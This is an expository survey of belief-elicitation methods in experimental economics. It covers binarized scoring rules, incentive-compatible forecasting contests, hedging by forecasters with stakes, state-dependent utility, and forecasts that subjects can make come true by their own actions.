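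Another group started with no details and saw its winning chances only after each round. False reports rose from 21.7 per cent in the first two rounds to 34.2 per cent in the last two, which supports the finding that this information increases false reporting. The group's results fit less well with an attraction to safe middle reports, because when the truth was not 0.5, 27.5 per cent of its final reports were too close to 0 or 1 and only 8.7 per cent lay between the truth and 0.5.

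The second test removed beliefs altogether. Danz and colleagues offered 162 people eleven pairs of lottery tickets, such as a red ticket with a 96 per cent chance of $8 and a blue one with a 36 per cent chance. Participants knew that the red ticket would count with a probability of 20 per cent in one decision and 30 per cent in the other. At most 29.6 per cent chose the best pair in the first case, and at most 43.2 per cent in the second. Carelessness could explain some of these errors, because the best pair beat its neighbours by only one percentage point, but it doesn't explain their direction. In the 30 per cent case, 18.5 per cent of people chose one of the three pairs that were more extreme than the best one, while 38.3 per cent chose one of the two pairs on its other side, up to and including the safe middle pair, which gave a 75 per cent chance on either ticket.

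Such errors can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition and asked participants how likely they were to have come first in their group of four. When participants weren't given details of the payoffs, men were 15 points more confident than women who had performed equally well. With the details, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant.

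### Later evidence

Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards the centre. The reanalysis makes an error in the original analysis unlikely, but it adds no new subjects. For a new replication from Freiberg, registered as *Replication*, Lehmann (2025) asked people at a conference about the odds in the UK National Lottery. Lehmann hoped for 140 participants but got eight, too few to settle the matter, and the registration lists no results.

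Healy reports new experiments that point the other way. He and Kagel had students at Ohio State University answer questions both alone and in pairs. They read the pairs' chat messages for signs of deliberate misreporting. Under the binarized rule, 96.6 per cent of individuals gave the right answer when the probability was 60 per cent, and 84.8 per cent when it was 50 per cent. About ten pairs experimented with the payoff calculator, mostly on questions they had no idea how to answer, but almost none knowingly misreported their beliefs. The 60 and 50 per cent questions are easy and make a lenient test, since payoff details made no difference at 50 per cent in Pittsburgh either. But an online study with about 100 people per group also failed to reproduce the Pittsburgh result. Healy suspects that result came from the screen used in Pittsburgh, where subjects set their report with a slider while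 the chances of winning changed beside it.

Healy and Kagel then tried the linear rule, which rewards exaggeration. In preliminary results from more than 30 subjects, only one raised the possibility in the chat, and that person's partner dismissed it. If people stay honest even when the rule rewards lying, their honesty under the other rules may owe little to the incentives.

*A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with unpaid questions. The study gave online participants known probabilities and elicited them with the binarized rule, matching probabilities, or a plain question that paid nothing for accuracy. Both paid methods took more time and effort than the plain question and produced larger errors, especially the binarized rule. Participants who were good with probabilities made smaller errors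 under the matching method, but not under the binarized rule.

### Saying less, asking differently, or paying nothing

One response is to tell subjects that accurate reports give them the best chance of the prize, and leave out the numbers. This produced the fewest false reports in Pittsburgh, and only one of the 60 students in that group asked for the details afterwards. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about this approach because incentives are supposed to work through people's understanding of them. The approach also depends on trust, and a professional with a lot of money at stake would probably work out the payoffs herself. Healy's compromise is to explain the mechanism in the instructions but leave it off the screen where subjects answer.

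Holt calls binarization a "band-aid" and would replace it with choice menus like the 100-row list. In theory he is right, since a menu doesn't require respondents to combine chances, but the practical gain is less certain. Burfurd and Wilkening (2025), in *Experimental guidance for eliciting beliefs with the Stochastic Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism*, describe the matching method as "challenging to implement", and it still performed worse than the plain question online. Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precision. If a researcher only needs to know whether a belief exceeds 30 per cent, respondents can make a single choice between a prize if the event happens and a 30 per cent chance of the same prize, which makes it easier to see what they lose by answering wrongly.

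The case for paying nothing is strongest when the forecaster already knows the answer and has no reason to hide it, as in these experiments with known probabilities. It is weaker when a good forecast takes work. In the Ohio experiments, the group without payoff details did as well as the others on easy questions but worst on hard ones. Danz and colleagues also cite several earlier studies in which paid reports outperformed unpaid ones. Some distortions come from the question rather than the payment. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, finds that reports depend on an uninformative default built into the question, even with sound incentives.

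### Contests with a single prize

Forecasting contests also offer an all-or-nothing prize, but most give it to whoever has the highest score. A slightly better score then helps a forecaster only if it moves her into first place. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example in which one forecaster believes an event has probability 0.8 and another believes it has probability 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has probability 0.2. If she reports 0.95 instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has probability 0.8.

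The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results, held on the data science site Kaggle, reasoned this way. He said he had modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, and then submitted the forecast most likely to finish in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without a random element can always make honesty strictly best. There are only finitely many possible winners but infinitely many possible reports, so some misreports must do just as well as the truth. Their remedy is a lottery in which scores set the chances. Dividing each forecaster's score by the total would not work, because the total depends on the outcome and so biases reports towards the less likely one. They instead compare each forecaster's score, on a proper rule that runs from 0 to 1, with the average score of her rivals. With n forecasters, her chance of winning is

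(1 + her score − average score of the others)/n.

These chances are never negative and always sum to 1. Her report affects only her own score, so her chance of winning the prize is highest when her expected score is highest, which happens when she reports honestly.

With the quadratic rule, the forecaster who believes 0.8 has a 50.5 per cent chance of winning if she reports honestly and 49.4 per cent if she reports 0.95. Honesty is again the better choice, but her chance of winning is close to half either way. The most accurate forecaster always has the highest chance of winning, though often by a small margin. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, for two forecasters and one event, no other contest that rewards honesty does better under mild technical conditions.

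A second version, for many events, holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of events grows, the chance that the best forecaster wins approaches 100%. This version keeps forecasters honest only if learning about one event would not change their beliefs about another. That assumption may be reasonable for unrelated questions, but not for election results in neighbouring states.

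Both versions assume that forecasters care only about winning the prize and that they all report before the first outcome is known. Attitudes to risk don't matter, and neither does what a forecaster thinks her rivals know. She must still combine the chances correctly, as under the binarized rule, and the incentive to report honestly weakens as the number of entrants grows. In a lottery on one event with 1,000 entrants, a report that differs from her belief by 0.1 lowers her chance of winning by a thousandth of a percentage point, an average loss of ten dollars if the prize is a million dollars.

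## Forecasters who have a stake in the event or can hedge

Paying in chances of a prize removes the effect of risk aversion only if the prize is worth as much to the forecaster when the event happens as when it doesn't. A farmer whose crop needs rain, for example, will usually value the prize differently if it rains than if it doesn't. Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler set out the general problem in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988; reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 1999), which covers lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes. The forecaster has to price the notes, which pay a fixed sum if the event happens. All three methods elicit her true belief if her utility is linear. If her utility is curved, lotteries still do, as long as she has no other stake in the event. If she has both a stake and curved utility, her answer can differ from her belief under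 any of the three.

Smaller payments do not solve this. De Finetti had argued that they make the curve in the forecaster's utility negligible, but Kadane and Winkler (1987) showed in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation* that honest reporting also requires the rest of her fortune to be independent of the event. Suppose the farmer has square-root utility and is four times as rich after rain as after a dry day. An extra cent is worth half as much to her after rain, so as the payments shrink, the odds she reports for rain approach half the odds she believes. If she thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, her reported probability of rain approaches one third.

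### One stake under two rules

Suppose the forecaster gains an amount Δ if the event happens. With linear utility, this adds pΔ to her expected payoff whatever she reports, so her best report is still p.

Now suppose her utility is the square root of her total wealth, she owns nothing else, her belief is 0.5 and Δ is 1. Under the quadratic rule, she ends up with 2 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it does not. With the stake included, the earlier condition for her best report becomes

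(1 − r)/√(2 − (1 − r)²) = r/√(1 − r²).

Squaring both sides and multiplying out gives

(1 − r)² − r²(1 − r)² = 2r² − r²(1 − r)².

The second term is the same on both sides, which leaves (1 − r)² = 2r². So 1 − r = √2·r, and r = √2 − 1, or about 0.414.

Under the binarized rule with a prize of 1, the prize takes her from 1 to 2 if the event happens, which adds √2 − 1 to her utility. If the event doesn't happen, the prize takes her from 0 to 1 and adds a full 1. Leaving out the utility she has without the prize, she maximises

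0.5(√2 − 1)[1 − (1 − r)²] + 0.5[1 − r²].

Setting the derivative to zero gives (√2 − 1)(1 − r) = r, so r = 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293. Using matching probabilities gives the same answer, because she again compares a prize she wins when she is rich with one she may win when she is poor.

The binarized rule does worse here because it can leave her with nothing, and her square-root utility curve is steepest near zero. The quadratic rule pays her about 0.83 even if the event does not happen. The difference nearly disappears if she has other money. With 10 in the bank, she reports about 0.489 under either rule.

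### When the stake is not money

A forecaster can have a stake in an event without owning anything whose value depends on it. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed by a neurological disease. She thinks he has a 10 per cent chance of recovering within a year, and money would be worth more to her if he recovered and they could spend it together. Her utility is state-dependent, meaning that the value of a given sum to her depends on which event occurs as well as on how much money she has.

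Under the binarized rule, the odds she reports equal the odds she believes, multiplied by the prize's value to her if he recovers and divided by its value to her if he does not. If the prize is worth twice as much to her after a recovery, she believes odds of 1:9 but reports 2:9, or about 18 per cent. A woman who believed 18 per cent and valued the prize equally whether or not he recovered would give the same report. She would also make the same choices among all other bets on his recovery, so an observer could not distinguish the two women by offering more bets of this kind.

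Some decision theorists don't consider this a problem, because both descriptions predict the same bets. Tsakas replies that people often want to know a forecaster's beliefs for reasons other than predicting their bets. For example, an investor who asks a property expert about future house prices wants to use the answer in her own decisions, not to predict whether the expert will buy a house.

### When the forecaster can also bet

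A forecaster may also choose her stake. Suppose she can bet on rain at odds of k to 1, so that each dollar brings a profit of k dollars if it rains and is lost if it stays dry. Write U′(rain) and U′(dry) for the value of an extra dollar at her final wealth in each case. She raises her bet until

p·k·U′(rain) = (1 − p)·U′(dry).

Her best report under the quadratic rule, or any other smooth proper rule that pays money, satisfies

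p(1 − r)·U′(rain) = (1 − p)r·U′(dry).

Dividing the second equation by the first gives (1 − r)/k = r, so r = 1/(1 + k). Her report therefore doesn't depend on her belief. She reports 0.5 at even odds and 0.25 at 3 to 1.

Armantier and Treich prove that this holds over a whole range of beliefs. Within that range, a forecaster who becomes more confident of rain bets more on it but doesn't change her report. She reports the market price of a claim that pays a dollar if it rains, which the elicitor could have looked up. Her report changes with her belief only when she bets nothing or has reached the limit on her bet.

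The forecast payment also distorts her betting. At odds of 3 to 1 against rain, a report of 0.25 pays her more on dry days than on rainy ones, so she may bet on rain to even out her income, even when the bet loses money on average.

### What subjects do

Armantier and Treich's theory also covers fixed stakes. Under any proper rule, a gain tied to the event lowers a risk-averse forecaster's report or leaves it unchanged. This can improve accuracy, because risk aversion alone makes reports on unlikely events too high. Under the quadratic rule with a stake of half the maximum payment, the two effects cancel when the forecaster's belief is 0.25.

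The Ouagadougou experiment tested these predictions with 301 subjects. If the event happened, one group received a bonus of 2,000 CFA francs (half the top payment for a forecast) and another received 8,000. As predicted, reports on likely events were lower with the small bonus than with none, and lowest with the large one. Reports on the least likely events hardly changed. The distortions were smaller than the theory implies for risk-averse subjects, and reports did not become accurate at a probability of 25 per cent with the small bonus.

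Two more groups received 2,000 francs that they could keep or bet on the event, at even odds in one group and 3 to 1 in the other. Subjects tended to bet heavily on likely events while reporting lower probabilities for them than the basic group did, so the forecast served as insurance for the bet. But their reports still rose with the true probability in the range where theory predicts a constant answer. At 3 to 1, the average report matched the true probability at a little over 40 per cent, whereas theory predicts a match at 25. Subjects also bet some of the money on unlikely events and kept some of it when events were likely.

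The stakes were large for the subjects. In the group with tenfold payments, the top payment exceeded a graduate's average monthly starting salary. Hedging may matter less in laboratory experiments that pay only a few dollars.

Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2008) tested for hedging in *Belief Elicitation in Experiments* with a two-player game. The first player could take a safe 10 points for each of them or trust the second player. If the second player then cooperated, both received 14 points. If not, the first received 7 and the second 17. Each subject chose in both roles and guessed how many of the nine others in the session would cooperate as second player. A guess earned up to 15 points, depending on its accuracy.

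A cautious subject who chose to trust could hedge by guessing that fewer people would cooperate than she expected, because that guess would earn more if few did. One version of the experiment paid for both the game and the guess, which allowed this hedge. Another paid for only one of them, chosen at random. If subjects hedged, those in the first version would trust more often or guess lower. The researchers found neither effect, and they found no hedging in a similar task presented as a financial investment.

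Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010) reached a more qualified conclusion in the published article. Hedging was still not a major problem unless the opportunity was very prominent, but many subjects hedged when the opportunity was easy to see and the incentive was strong. Some also expected others to hedge and changed their own play in response. The results from Ouagadougou, where subjects made a forecast and a bet on the same event side by side, fit this pattern. These findings give little reason to expect that professional investors won't hedge when asked for forecasts, since they look for hedges as part of their job.

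### Paying for one task at random

An experimenter who pays for both the forecast and the other task can remove the hedge by paying for only one of them, chosen by a coin toss after the subject has made all her decisions. Her expected utility is then

½ × expected utility from the game + ½ × expected utility from the forecast payment.

If a random draw decides whether the game or the forecast is paid, the forecaster's report affects her pay only when the forecast is chosen. The game then pays her nothing, so she has no game earnings to hedge. Blanco and colleagues also raised the exchange rate between points and money to make up for the lower chance of payment. Random payment alone does not stop risk aversion from distorting a forecast paid by the quadratic rule, so the experimenter should pay for the forecast in chances of a prize.

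Another design gives each subject two partners. She plays the game with one and predicts the behaviour of the other, as in an earlier experiment by Armantier and Treich. This makes hedging less effective, but she may still be able to hedge somewhat if she thinks the two partners are likely to behave alike.

Neither design helps with the farmer, because random payment removes only the stakes that come from the experimenter's payments, and she keeps her crop whichever task the coin flip selects.

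### Measuring or offsetting the stake

If the elicitor knows the stake and the forecaster's utility function, she can calculate the forecaster's belief from the distorted report. In the square-root example, a binarized report of 0.293 corresponds to odds of 0.414 to 1. The prize is worth 0.414 times as much to the forecaster if the event happens as if it doesn't, so dividing the odds by 0.414 gives even odds, or a belief of 0.5.

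Offsetting the stake requires less information. The elicitor pays the forecaster an extra 1 if the event does not happen, so that she is equally rich either way before the forecast payment. The prize is then worth the same to her in both cases, and the binarized rule rewards an honest report even if the elicitor doesn't know her utility function. This is affordable when the stake is a small bonus in an experiment, but to offset the farmer's stake, the elicitor would have to insure her whole crop. For the woman with the sick husband, equalizing her wealth would not make money equally valuable in both cases.

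Armantier and Treich point out that outsiders usually cannot see what a forecaster has at stake. Choosing someone with no stake avoids the problem at first, but she may know little about the event because she had no reason to study it. She may also look for a hedge once she learns how the forecast will pay. Paying her in lottery tickets would work in theory if tickets also replaced her stake and any returns from hedging, but the elicitor would have to control all of these payments.

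### When the stake is hidden

According to Armantier and Treich, Edi Karni and Zvi Safra showed in 1995 that when the stake is hidden, methods that infer a belief from how the forecaster trades money in one event against money in the other cannot be free of bias. This holds even if the elicitor knows the utility function and can run several experiments.

Jean-Yves Jaffray and Karni proposed two ways around the problem in 1999, and *Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) summarises both. The first assumes that utility is bounded. The report then approaches the true belief as the payments grow without bound, because the stake matters less when it is small relative to the payment. Square-root utility is unbounded, but it shows the same tendency. In the earlier example, raising the binarized prize from 1 to 100 moves the report from 0.293 to about 0.475. The elicitor must therefore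 either pay large sums or ask about hypothetical ones.

The second method treats the stake as an unknown sum of money in each event. It elicits those sums first and then the belief, using standard techniques. Tsakas objects that the method needs a lot of data and does not cover people who care about the event for its own sake.

The economist Robin Hanson's insurance game is meant to elicit a forecaster's information instead of her personal belief. Participants play it before they learn anything relevant. In equilibrium, each participant afterwards treats lottery tickets as if she were risk neutral, had no stake in the event and started from a known common probability. If a scoring rule then pays her in tickets, her best report is that common probability, updated on what she has learned since the game.

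The result for forecasters who can bet gives some intuition for this. A forecaster who has fully adjusted her bets at known odds reports those odds, whatever her stake, and then updates her report from there as she learns more. If the known probability is 0.5 and she then sees a sign that is three times as likely before rain as before a dry day, she reports 0.75. The game requires participants who update their beliefs correctly and play the equilibrium, and it must start before the expert gets her information.

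Tsakas's 2021 method settles for less. It keeps the binarized rule and adds one choice that reveals whether the report is too high or too low. Suppose a Democrat has reported the chance that her party's candidate will win an election, for a prize of $10,000. The elicitor offers her two coin tosses:

- The first either pays her the prize and donates $10,000 to the candidate's campaign, or does neither.
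- The second does exactly one of the two.

Because the donation makes a win more likely, the first coin toss gives her the money when a win is more likely, and the second when it is less likely. She prefers the first if money is worth more to her after a win, which is also when the binarized rule makes her overstate the chance of a win. If she chooses the second, she has understated that chance, and if she is indifferent, her report was honest.

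The elicitor does not need to know how much the donation helps, only that the forecaster thinks it helps. The forecaster must care about the donation only for its effect on the election, so the method fails if she enjoys or disapproves of the donation itself. Both tosses must have even odds. The elicitor should choose at random whether to pay for the forecast or the coin toss, and make the donation only if the toss is chosen. Otherwise, the prospect of a donation could change the belief the elicitor is trying to measure.

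His 2022 paper shows how to recover the belief itself. The elicitor asks the forecaster about a second uncertainty, in which she has no stake once she knows how the event turned out. Suppose the sick husband has a 50 per cent chance of receiving a new drug in a trial and otherwise gets a placebo. His wife cares whether he recovers, but once she knows that, she doesn't care which he took. The elicitor can therefore use ordinary methods to ask her how likely it is that he took the placebo if he recovers, and how likely if he does not.

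Say she answers 25 per cent and 56.25 per cent. These must average to the known 50 per cent, weighted by her overall probability of recovery, R:

0.25R + 0.5625(1 − R) = 0.5, which gives R = 0.2.

The chance that he takes the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Dividing by the 0.5 chance that he takes the placebo gives a 10 per cent chance of recovery without the drug, which is the belief the elicitor wanted. If there is no trial, a doctor's favourable prediction can be used instead, provided the wife knows there is a 50 per cent chance that the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions are uninformative.

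The calculation assumes that she updates her probabilities correctly. People often find conditional questions hard, and if the drug would barely change her belief, small errors in the two answers can cause large errors in the result.

### Forecasters who can change their own action

A student who forecasts whether she will pass a test can make her forecast come true. If she thinks she has a 70 per cent chance of passing, an honest report gives her a 79 per cent chance of the prize under the binarized rule. If she reports zero and then fails on purpose, she is certain to win the prize.

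Paying her for one task chosen at random does not prevent this. It stops her from using the income from one task to insure the other, but if the forecast is chosen, her performance on the test still determines whether it is right.

The same problem can arise with a single multiple-choice question. Suppose a student gives answers A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0. A correct answer earns $10, and she can win $20 for reporting the probability that her answer is correct. The experimenter pays for one of the two tasks at random. Her average earnings, if she reports honestly after each answer, are:

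| Method for the forecast | Answers A, reports 0.4 | Answers D, reports 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binarized rule | $9.60 | $10.00 |
| Matching probabilities | $7.80 | $5.00 |

The binarized rule rewards her as much for being sure she is wrong as for being sure she is right, so she earns more by choosing an answer she knows is false than one she is unsure about. With matching probabilities, her chance of winning the $20 is (1 + q²)/2, where q is the probability that her answer is correct. She maximizes that chance by choosing the answer she thinks is most likely to be correct, which is also the best answer to the original question. The experimenter must let her bet on being right, because a bet on being wrong would reverse the incentive.

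In *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, Pęski and Stewart (2026) identify which questions a forecaster can be paid to answer without changing her best action. She can always be asked what payoff she expects from her action. She can also be asked for her expected regret, which is how far she expects that payoff to fall short of the best available. Matching probabilities work for both questions after some rescaling, because whatever raises her expected payoff from the main task also raises the value of the forecast payment.

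Other questions depend on what the main task pays:

| Question | Payment for the main task | Can a scheme reward it without distorting the action? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How likely is it that your answer is correct? | Fixed reward for the correct answer | Yes |
| How likely is it that your answer is correct? | Half the reward for a near miss, with at least four possible answers | No |
| What score do you expect? | Equal reward for each correct answer | Yes |
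| How likely is it that you scored above a given mark? | Equal reward for each correct answer | No |
| How much do you expect to improve from the first half to the second? | Equal reward for each correct answer | Yes, if the forecast reward is small enough |

Asking a student about a given mark fails because the answers that maximise her expected score may not maximise her chance of exceeding that mark. Pęski and Stewart illustrate this with a test that asks the same four-option question four times. Repeating the most likely answer is the best way to earn a high score, but a student who gives each answer once is certain to get exactly one right, so she can report with certainty that her score is above zero.

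They find a similar incentive in the original gender and competition experiment, which paid subjects for guessing their own rank. A subject with little hope of winning could perform badly on purpose, then correctly guess that she came last.

The negative results apply when the researcher asks for a single number that depends on the student's action. The researcher could instead ask for the probability that each of A, B, C and D is correct, whichever one the student chose. The student's choice does not affect which answer is correct, so an ordinary scoring rule and random payment are enough. This quickly becomes impractical for a whole test, because the researcher would need a probability for every possible combination of correct answers.

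The positive results hold only if the researcher knows what the student gains from each action. If passing earns a fixed reward and nothing else matters to the student, the researcher can use matching probabilities to elicit her chance of passing, since failing on purpose would reduce her earnings from both the test and the forecast. If she also dislikes studying, the forecast payment can change how hard she works, even if it gives her no reason to choose a wrong answer.
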